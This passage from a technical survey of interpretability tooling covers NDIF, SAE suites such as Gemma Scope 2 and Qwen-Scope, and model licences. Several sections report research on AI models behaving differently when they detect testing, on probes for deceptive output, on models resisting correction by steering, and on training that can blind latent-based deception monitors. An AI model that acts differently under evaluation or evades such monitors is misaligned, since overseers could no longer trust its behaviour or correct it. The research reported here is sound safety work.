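3. NDIF runs the model with those operations inserted at the right places.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, the code sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with the opposite of its normal completion. The same code runs on the researcher's own machine or remotely, depending on one setting.

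NDIF users send a graph of permitted operations rather than arbitrary programs, so many users can safely share one copy of a model. Anthropic's internal tool Garcon needed a separate copy for each researcher. Sharing also means that users don't have to wait for the weights to load. In tests on Meta's older OPT models, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF faster than a dedicated server for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

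On a single server, the choice of library made little difference to speed. Activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B took about a third of a second with either NNsight or TransformerLens. But loading the model took 21 seconds with TransformerLens, compared with six with NNsight, probably because TransformerLens rewrites the weights first.

Remote access has limits that open weights don't. Researchers can use only the models NDIF hosts, and they need permission from the model's provider, which for Llama means accepting Meta's licence. As with Ember, a study that depends on a hosted service may be hard to repeat if the service closes, although NDIF's code is public and another institution could run its own copy.

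### Safety research on large chat models

Some properties that safety researchers want to study are weak or absent in small models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether an argument it wrote was deceptive. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were right 70% to 80% of the time on models above 7 billion.

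A model's size can also change how well a method works. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 on questions about refusal, and found that steering had less effect on the larger models (*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*). A safety method that works on Gemma 2 2B might therefore do much less on the larger models that people use.

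#### Resistance to steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while turning up an SAE latent unrelated to the question. They looked for cases where a model went off topic and then corrected itself while the steering was still on. Only Llama 3.3 70B did this often enough to study. In one case, they asked it about calculating probabilities and turned up a latent for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. A grading model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

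With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved it in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and the three Gemma 2 models each restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

To find the latents involved, the team used Ember to compare answers that matched their questions with answers shuffled onto the wrong ones, and found 26 latents that differed. Setting these to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random latents with similar activity did not reduce them. The 26 latents explain only part of the behaviour, and many of their labels have no obvious connection with staying on topic.

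Another experiment suggests that the model may not need to monitor its own activations to restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted even more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases, so reading off-topic text is enough to set off a correction. It is harder to explain why, under steering, the text after a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the team supplied an on-topic passage of the same length and let the model continue. The team could not rule out that the correction may give the model better context than the supplied passage does.

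A small model would have been a poor substitute, partly because small models so rarely correct themselves. This last experiment used 447 successful corrections. Gemma 2 2B restarted five times in 4,948 responses, and at that rate 447 restarts would have taken over 440,000 responses. The team also could not easily train a small model to correct itself. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

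These results don't prove that size is the cause. McKenzie and colleagues note that the five models also differ in architecture and training. The SAEs differ too, since Goodfire trained its SAEs on chat models, whereas the Gemma Scope SAEs in the study were trained on base models. The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 with directions from an SAE for layer 50, because this gave better results. Directions that did not come from an SAE produced a similar rate of successful corrections in the 70B model (3.6%), so the behaviour is not limited to Goodfire's latents.

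The finding matters for safety because a model that recovers from steering is harder to attack through its activations, but also harder to correct that way.

#### Awareness of being tested

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) examined whether Llama 3.3 70B represents the difference between a test and ordinary use. A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave better in safety tests than elsewhere.

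The team built probes from the difference between the model's average activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about being deployed. This method is the simplest baseline in AxBench. They made one probe for each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 in total. They then compared the best probe for each dataset with simpler ways to sort the prompts, such as by length, to check whether it was relying on something trivial. The probes could separate real test prompts from ordinary ones. This suggests that the model represents the difference, but it isn't evidence that the model acts on it.

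The study needed a model that could plausibly recognise a test, and a capable chat model was the safest choice. But the study included no smaller model for comparison, so it gives no evidence that 70 billion parameters are necessary. A year later, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied the same question in six open models, including Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, so Llama 3.3 70B may have been more convenient than necessary.

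### Factual recall from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B

Researchers also use larger models to check older findings. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* repeated a 2024 study in which Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy the false statement and answer "Google". The 2024 study found that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives, mostly by promoting or suppressing the copying.

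The team reproducing the work first had to filter the prompts, which should have included only facts that the model knew. Even without the false statement, GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly. The team then confirmed the main results on both original models. In GPT-2 small, multiplying the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. These heads are the two negative name movers from the IOI circuit, so it makes sense that strengthening them would reduce copying.

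Only some of these findings held on Llama 3.1 8B. The two answers still competed, and information about the false one was still concentrated at the position where it appeared in the prompt. But the team found no small group of heads that determined the answer. One head strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. Switching off that one head, or strengthening the two heads that contributed most to the true answer, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

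Size can't easily explain the difference, because Pythia 6.9B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 8B and has such heads. The amount of training data might explain it, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 50 times as much text. The difference might also come from the method. The team used the logit lens to find the important heads, and in Llama it showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers and then a sudden jump in the last layer. The tuned lens or path patching might find heads that the logit lens missed, but the team tried neither.

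Part of the GPT-2 small result also depended on the prompts, so the original finding was narrower than it had seemed even for that model. In many prompts, the correct answer was a company whose name appears in the product's name, such as the Honda Aviator. Strengthening the two heads made the model favor the factual answer for cars, computers and telecoms, but in every other category it still mostly copied the false one.

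All the experiments ran on one H100 and took 57 hours, plus 40.5 hours for tests and failed runs. TransformerLens already supported all three models. By 2025, a small university team could run a check like this, and it needed no SAEs.

### The Llama licence

Meta's community licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 let researchers use, change and redistribute the models free of charge. The conditions that could affect research mostly apply when someone publishes a thing they made with Llama:

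- They have to include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama".
- If they used Llama or its outputs to train or improve another AI model, that model's name has to begin with "Llama".
- They and their users have to follow Meta's acceptable use policy.

A separate rule requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a licence, which hardly concerns interpretability researchers.

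The Llama license requires the name of any distributed AI model trained using Llama or its outputs to begin with "Llama". This rule could apply to SAEs, since researchers train them on Llama's activations. The names of Llama Scope and Goodfire's files do begin with "Llama", though not necessarily because of the rule. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the word comes near the end.

The acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 forbids users from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. As with Gemma, this is the most awkward clause for safety research, because it could cover experiments on refusals. Like Google, Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks it, and that user must then delete the model.

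University groups, a start-up and several safety teams published work on Llama despite its licence. Compared with the licences for GPT-2 and Pythia, it adds a registration step, some labelling and some legal uncertainty. These are obstacles, but smaller ones than having to buy two or three graphics cards.

### Llama after Meta's move to Muse

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was less convenient for research because its smallest version has 109 billion parameters, or about 218 GB of weights at 16 bits. Meta dropped the Llama name for its next model, Muse Spark, as Axios reported in April 2026 in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, according to the Hindustan Times in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

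The weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B are still available under the same licences, and so are their SAEs. A model that no longer changes also has the advantage that results from different years remain comparable. Researchers kept using GPT-2 small for years after OpenAI had moved on to newer models.

Researchers kept using GPT-2 small because its circuits were known, but they chose Llama 3.3 70B largely for its abilities. Those abilities lose their value as better open models appear. Researchers have no newer Llama to move to, and Muse Glimmer, like any new model, would need its own SAEs. They still test new methods on Llama 3.3 70B, though its place in work on model behaviour is less secure. The only Llama among the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* is a 49-billion-parameter model that Nvidia derived from Llama 3.3 70B.

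## Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2, 2025 to 2026

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 without SAEs, although Gemma 2 2B had launched with a full suite. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority that same month, but it still trained the Gemma Scope 2 suite for Gemma 3 and published it on 19 December 2025.

The team now saw SAEs mainly as a tool for other people's work. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about large-scale circuit analysis and debugging strange model behaviour. They moved to Gemma 3 because it is more capable than Gemma 2, and they wanted researchers to be able to trace circuits across many layers. They also wanted to cover chat models better, so that researchers could study refusals, jailbreaks and whether a model's written reasoning matches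 its internal computation. The first suite had covered only one chat model, Gemma 2 9B, at three layers.

### What the suite contains

Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Its SAEs cover the same three sites in each layer as those in the first Gemma Scope. It offers a wider choice of SAEs and transcoders for four layers of each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

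| Type | Layers | Model sizes | Latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs | Every layer | All five | 16K, 262K |
| SAEs | Four chosen layers | All five | 16K, 65K, 262K; 1M (residual stream only) |
| Transcoders | Every layer | All five | 16K, 262K |
| Transcoders | Four chosen layers | All five | 16K, 65K, 262K |
| Crosscoders | Four layers at once | All five | 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All layers at once | 270M and 1B | 262K, 524K |

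McDougall and colleagues list chat versions of everything in the table. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4B chat model also lists a folder of crosscoders.

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters. That is about five times as much data as for the first suite, and storing it at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $2.2 million a month. The parameter count looks conservative. A residual-stream SAE with 262,144 latents for Gemma 3 27B has 2.8 billion parameters, more than the whole of Gemma 2 2B. With one SAE for each of the 62 layers, at two levels of sparsity, for both the base and chat versions, these SAEs alone have about 700 billion parameters.

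At 16 bits, the weights of Gemma 3 27B take up 54 GB, so the model and a large SAE fit together on one 80 GB graphics card. Circuit tracing takes more memory because even the smaller transcoders for all 62 layers have 10.9 billion parameters, or 44 GB at four bytes each. A researcher therefore needs a second card or lower precision.

### Matryoshka training and feature absorption

The new SAEs use Matryoshka training, the method that did well on SAEBench. It is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proved that an SAE can absorb features without losing any reconstruction quality.

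Take a direction $f_1$ for female names and a direction $f_2$ for the name "Lily", both of length 1 and at right angles. In a simplified model, the activation *h* is $f_1$ on most female names and $f_1 + f_2$ on "Lily". An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents on "Lily". It can save one like this:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - f_2)\cdot h\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot h), \qquad \hat h = z_1 f_1 + z_2 (f_1 + f_2)$$

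On "Lily", only the second latent is active and the output is $f_1 + f_2$, while on other female names only the first is active and the output is $f_1$. Both reconstructions are perfect with one active latent each, so a penalty on active latents favours this arrangement. But a researcher who looked at the first latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports this case in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, a latent for female words activated on "Lily". The corresponding latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents did not, because another latent activated on the name instead.

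With Matryoshka training, this saving increases the reconstruction error. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the Lily latent is probably too specialised to be in that group. On "Lily", the group's squared error is 1 (the part due to $f_2$) if the female-name latent is active, and 2 if it is inactive. The error increases by the same amount in every other group that lacks the Lily latent.

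Bussmann's team tested Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent on average to represent a word's first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

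Matryoshka training matters more for large SAEs. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs with far more latents than that. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether Matryoshka training also solves feature splitting.

### Skip transcoders

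Part of what an MLP does is linear. It might, for example, rotate some of the information in its input without combining it in any new way. An ordinary transcoder has to use latents for this, even though there is no new concept for them to represent. A skip transcoder handles the linear part with a separate matrix:

$$\hat y = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$$

Here *x* is the MLP's input and $\hat y$ is the estimate of its output. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ has *d*² entries, or 1.3 million for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 38 million parameters in a transcoder with 16,384 latents.

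McDougall's team trained every transcoder with and without the matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$, and found that including it improved reconstruction at a given L0. It also makes the transcoder harder to read, because whatever passes through $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ has no latents and so no labels. The connection is linear, though, so a researcher can still calculate how much one latent influences another through it.

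### Choosing the sparsity in advance

In the first Gemma Scope, the team controlled sparsity through λ, the penalty for each active latent, and had to see what L0 resulted. For the new suite it chose a target, $L^\star_0$, and penalised any departure from it:

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star_0}\big(\|z\|_0 - L^\star_0\big)^2$$

With a target of 50, the penalty is 4λ when 40 or 60 latents are active, and 100λ when 100 are. The old penalty would have kept pushing the number of active latents down even at 40. Researchers can now compare layers and model sizes at similar levels of sparsity, which the model card groups as small (an L0 of 10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) and large (60 to 150). Google recommends medium SAEs with 65K or 262K latents for most work other than circuit analysis.

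The SAEs still use JumpReLU, the thresholded activation function from the first suite. JumpReLU had tended to produce a few latents that were active on a large share of tokens, so McDougall and colleagues added a penalty aimed at these latents. They report that no latent is now active on more than 10% of tokens.

### SAEs for chat models

For each chat model, the team started from the base model's SAEs and trained them further on conversations. It took users' prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had that Gemma chat model write the replies. This trained the SAEs on the model's own replies, whereas the original replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from other chatbots.

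Starting from the base SAEs shortens training and makes it easier to compare the base and chat SAEs. Each latent in the chat SAE begins as a copy of the latent with the same number in the base SAE, so researchers can check how chat training changed it. With chat SAEs trained from scratch, they would first have to work out which latents correspond. But an SAE that starts from the base model's concepts may be slower to find ones that exist only in the chat model, though the team cites earlier work in which few latents needed replacing.

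### Why only the smallest models have cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for several layers of the residual stream, so a concept that persists across them needs only one latent. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder latent reads from one of the four chosen layers and writes to that layer and any later ones. Cross-layer transcoders do something similar with MLPs but cover every layer of the model.

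Both kinds need a decoder for every pair of layers they connect, so their size grows with the square of the number of layers. The formula from Barez and colleagues gives these totals for 16,384 latents per layer, a number chosen here for comparison:

| Model | Layers | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 0.4B | 2.0B |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1.0B | 7.1B |
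| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2.9B | 26B |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 6.0B | 77B |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 10.9B | 178B |

A cross-layer transcoder for the 27B model would have more than six times as many parameters as the model itself. Training at full precision with the usual optimiser, which stores two running averages per parameter, takes at least 12 bytes of memory per parameter. That would be 2.1 TB, which would require 27 graphics cards with 80 GB each, before counting activations.

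McDougall and colleagues used only the decoders of active latents, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This didn't reduce the number of parameters, which they had to split across many chips. They also saved training time by building each multi-layer model from latents in the finished single-layer ones. Joining these latents together produced many copies of the same concept, so whenever they picked a latent from an early layer, they excluded the most similar ones in later layers.

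Training crosscoders on four layers was computationally feasible at every model size. With the same number of latents for each layer, a crosscoder has 1.75 times as many parameters as four separate SAEs. But it covers only four depths in the residual stream, so anyone tracing a full circuit in Gemma 3 4B or above has to use per-layer transcoders. This limitation may not matter much, given the evidence that cross-layer transcoders can hide intermediate steps.

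### How well the suite works

As in the first suite, wider SAEs and higher L0s improve reconstruction, and replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction damages the model's predictions more than replacing an MLP or attention output. To measure interpretability, McDougall's team had a language model describe each latent from examples, then use the description to pick out other passages on which the latent was active. Rarely active latents scored slightly higher. On Gemma 3 1B, neither the number of latents nor L0 affected the scores much.

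The team also compared attribution graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. On Gemma 3 1B, given the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", the cross-layer version needed fewer latents to account for the same share of influence on the prediction, and skip connections reduced the number further. The team reports that this generally held on other graphs. A smaller graph is easier to read, but this comparison can't show whether the graph matches the steps the model takes.

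McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no agreed measure of a good SAE, and that SAEs introduce errors and miss some concepts. They ask others to find practical tasks on which SAEs can be compared with simple baselines. SAEs had done worse than such baselines in early 2025, and the new suite came without evidence that it would do better.

### Research with Gemma Scope 2

By mid-2026, other researchers were treating Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 as a normal choice. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether automatic labels for latents still fit when the text changes language, script or wording. It used Gemma 3 27B as its main model to "audit the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". The team analysed all 62 layers with SAEs of 16,384 latents, then repeated the core analyses on Gemma 3 1B and 12B and on Llama 3.1 8B. The overall pattern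 held on all of them. It was clearest at the last token alone, and averaging over the whole text blurred the differences between conditions.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for circuits that language-model agents use to write, read and manage stored information. The team first ran its experiments on Qwen 3, then repeated them on the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B using Google's transcoders. For each operation, it used 70% of the prompts to select up to ten latents and the rest to test them, with random latents from the same layers as a control.

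On the 1B model, the latents for managing memory had a clear causal effect (a gap of 0.27), but those for writing and reading had almost none (0.06 and 0.05). On the 4B model, the gaps for writing and reading were 0.29 and 0.33, and much of the activity was at layer 31 of 34. In Qwen 3, circuits for managing memory had also appeared at a smaller model size than those for writing and reading. Two sizes of Gemma are too few to show at what size the change happens, but they can be compared directly because Google had trained the same kind of transcoder for both.

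*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studied instability in the sets of latents that SAEs activate, using all five sizes of Gemma 3 as well as GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steered the chat version of Gemma 3 27B with latents at layer 31, one of the four layers where Gemma Scope 2 has the widest choice of SAEs. Emergent misalignment is when training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

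### Gemma 2 2B after its successor

New papers on SAEs themselves often stayed with Gemma 2 2B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) ran experiments on its layer 12, the layer SAEBench uses, with SAEs from the first Gemma Scope. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) tested how much text an SAE needs. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.797 when a classifier could use only one latent, compared with 0.805 for one trained on 500 million. These examples show that researchers were still using Gemma 2 2B for new work ten months after Gemma Scope 2 came out, though not how common this was across the field.

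For this kind of research, a more capable model offers little benefit, and changing models makes scores harder to compare with earlier ones. Even switching to another well-supported model can take extra work. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) mainly studied the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and also included Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It needed custom code to run the Llama SAEs because the version of SAELens it used didn't apply Llama Scope's thresholds and scaling automatically.

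Researchers who stay with Gemma 2 2B alone also risk mistaking mechanisms specific to that model for general ones. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) repeated a search for attention heads that handle facts which change over time, such as who holds an office. It found three such heads in Gemma 2 2B but none in Qwen3 4B or Llama 3.2 1B.

Both generations also remained in public tools. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed all ten Gemma 3 models, but the example graph on its home page still showed Gemma 2 2B on the Dallas prompt. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the demo for the new suite, directs newcomers to the original Gemma Scope demo first because the older demo has more material for beginners.

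### Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 in four sizes, ranging from models for phones to one with 31 billion parameters. It was the first Gemma under the Apache 2.0 licence, which The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) called a significant shift. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says the change lets developers build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

For interpretability researchers, this removed most of the uncertainty in the earlier terms. They no longer have to decide whether an SAE counts as a "Model Derivative", attach a list of prohibited uses when they share one, or worry that an experiment on refusals breaks the rules. Google also gave up the right to restrict uses it objects to. Apache 2.0 mainly requires people who redistribute the model to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed.

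But Google released Gemma 4 without SAEs. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of how models refuse dangerous biology questions, had to train its own for Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest size. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed one set of Gemma 4 SAEs, credited to David Chanin and dated to June on its *Gemma-4-E2B* page. These SAEs use Matryoshka training. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* also covers the 31B model, with 131K latents at layer 30.

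In *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, Chanin and other participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had already used leftover compute to train SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Another outside release, *gemma-loupe*, covers all 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B with 49,152 latents per layer and about 5.3 billion parameters in total. Outsiders can evidently cover a small model without a large company's help, but no one has yet covered the 31B model as fully as Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3.

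SAEs for the base models may also work poorly on Gemma 4's chat versions. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, Tawfeek (2026) ran three base-model SAEs from Decode Research on the chat version of the next size up, E4B. At layer 21, the explained variance was −268, meaning the squared error was 269 times the variance of the activations. After further training on about 25 million tokens, all three SAEs explained 81% to 87% of the variance. These results come from one person, with a single run per layer. They differ sharply from those for Gemma 2 9B, where base SAEs had worked almost as well on the chat model.

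Some researchers chose Gemma 4 for work that did not need an existing suite of SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained its own SAEs on E2B's layer 26 activations at the 280 positions that represent each image. Gemma Scope 2 would not have been an obvious substitute, because Google had trained that suite's SAEs on text.

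## Qwen and the spread across many models, 2026

In April 2026, the month Google released Gemma 4 without SAEs, Alibaba's Qwen team released a suite of SAEs for seven of its own models. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) described it the following month in *Qwen-Scope*. Researchers were already using Qwen models. MIB had included Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and outsiders had trained a few SAEs for other sizes. Qwen-Scope was far larger than those earlier sets and, like Gemma Scope, came from the company that made the models.

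### What Qwen-Scope contains

| Model | Type | Layers | Width | Latents per SAE | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Dense | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 48 | 2,048 | 32K, 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |
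| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 40 | 2,048 | 32K, 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) |

Qwen-Scope has 544 SAEs in 14 groups, two for each model. Each group has one SAE for every layer, all at the same setting. All the SAEs use OpenAI's TopK design and reconstruct the residual stream. The suite has no SAEs for attention or MLP outputs and no transcoders, so researchers can't trace circuits with it the way they can with either Gemma Scope release.

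Deng's team used the base version of every model except Qwen3.5-27B, for which it used the chat version. According to Qwen's model card for one group, base SAEs are usually good enough for studying later versions of the same model. That was roughly true of Gemma 2 9B but badly wrong for one layer of Gemma 4 E4B, so it needs checking each time.

The training text came from Qwen's unpublished pretraining data. Alibaba Cloud puts the amount at 500 million tokens, far fewer than the billions Google used for Gemma Scope. The smaller amount may not matter much, because in the October 2026 study of how much text an SAE needs, ten times as much text barely improved the score on Gemma 2 2B. But that study used a smaller model, and in their account of the training, Deng and colleagues give no reconstruction scores that would settle the question. They do report that almost all the SAEs ended up with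 very few dead latents.

They also left out activations with extremely large values, which were most common at the first token of a text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Training minimises squared error, so an activation 100 times as long as usual could count 10,000 times as much. Leaving them out may make the SAEs unreliable at the first token in those two models.

### Why mixture-of-experts models get wider SAEs

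In a dense model, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many MLPs per layer, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. Leaving out normalisation, the layer computes

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\, E_i(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the residual stream after attention, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of experts the router picked, $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is its weight. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on any one token.

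The residual stream of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 entries, the same as that of Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen-Scope uses 16 latents per entry for dense models. That ratio would give both models 32,768 latents, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly 18 times as many parameters. Deng and colleagues therefore added SAEs with 64 latents per entry, explaining only briefly that these are meant to capture finer detail. The larger model probably needs more latents because its different experts write different kinds of information into one narrow stream, packing more concepts into each entry. Gao and colleagues had also found that larger models need more latents.

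The wider SAEs have 537 million parameters each, or 25.8 billion for all 48 layers, almost as many as the model. The two groups of SAEs for each MoE model differ in L0 as well as width, so it is hard to tell what the extra latents add. If the wider SAE reconstructs better, that could be because it has more latents or because twice as many are active.

MoE models also make patching harder to interpret. A change to the residual stream can make the router pick different experts, so the patched run may use different weights than the original. Gradient-based approximations such as edge attribution patching could miss this, because they rely on small changes having smooth effects.

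### Training a model with its own latents

Deng and colleagues used the SAEs to reduce unexpected language switching, such as a model changing to Chinese partway through an English answer. Standard fine-tuning trains the model on good answers but doesn't explicitly penalise this mistake.

To find the latents for a language, the team took each latent's average activity on text in that language and subtracted its average on text in other languages. The value of the Chinese latent rose over the tokens just before a model switched to Chinese. Subtracting the latent's direction from the residual stream at that point made switching less common, while subtracting an unrelated language's latent had almost no effect.

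They then added a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{s} \mathrm{ReLU}(u_s - \alpha_s)$$

Here $u_s$ is the encoder's value for latent *s* before TopK, and $\alpha_s$ is that latent's average value in the language of the text. Suppose a Chinese latent averages −0.5 on English. A value of 1.5 on an English word then adds a penalty of 2.0λ, and a value of −0.8 adds none. A threshold of zero would miss a value of −0.1, which is already above average.

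The table shows the percentage of responses that contained text in the wrong language after training on the larger of two datasets.

| Training | 1.7B, Chinese | 1.7B, Russian | 1.7B, Korean | 8B, Chinese | 8B, Russian | 8B, Korean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
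| With a penalty that uses no SAE | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| With the SAE penalty | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The SAE penalty worked very well on the 1.7B model. On the 8B model, it was barely better than the alternatives for Chinese, the most common problem. Deng and colleagues say the penalty doesn't harm general ability, but in their 8B tests, MMLU fell by 2.1 points and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 2.9, while coding improved by 2.4. The other methods changed scores by similar amounts or more, so these differences may be noise.

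The comparison also lacks the baseline that beat SAEs in AxBench, a direction made by subtracting average activations. The team had labelled text in each language, so it could have computed such a direction and penalised it. Without that test, it is unclear whether the SAE was necessary.

A second experiment aimed to reduce endless repetition. The team first used latents to steer the model towards better answers during reinforcement learning, but steering alone couldn't produce correct reasoning. The team then strengthened the repetition latents to produce bad answers for the model to learn from, which cut repetition much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. It did not penalise these latents directly because they are also active when repetition is appropriate, such as when a user asks the model to repeat a question.

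### Purpose and licence

Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope so that outsiders could study how models work, with an emphasis on circuits and safety. The Qwen team wanted to help developers improve models, and its paper covers steering, choosing benchmarks, classifying and generating data, and training. An SAE on the residual stream is enough for all of these uses, which may be why the team didn't train transcoders.

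Deng and colleagues also suggest using latents to monitor models for deception and hidden objectives, but this can conflict with training models to suppress latents. After such training, low activity on a latent is weaker evidence that the behaviour has stopped, because the model may now do the same thing without using that latent. Anyone can check for language switching by reading the output, but for deception the latent might be the best evidence available.

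Qwen3.5-27B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Qwen's model card for the SAEs on Qwen3-30B-A3B lists the company's own licence. This is the reverse of Gemma 2, where only the SAEs had a permissive licence. Qwen had written its own licences before, including one for Qwen2.5-72B that ScanCode LicenseDB's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* classes as free but proprietary.

The card also bans using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's abilities for anything other than scientific research. It separately bans producing harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", but it is unclear whether research is exempt from this ban. Safety researchers often need harmful text, and Qwen's own team used these SAEs to help generate jailbreak-style prompts for safety training data. Users who break the rules automatically lose their permission, and the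 project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean.

Researchers who dislike these terms can train their own SAEs on the Apache-licensed models. One outsider did this for a later model in *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which covers all 64 layers with 40,960 latents each. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of code, again for a practical purpose, which was to choose latents to help train a draft model. The SAEs have about 27 billion parameters in total, as many as the model, and they show that a full suite for a model this size no longer has to come from a large company.

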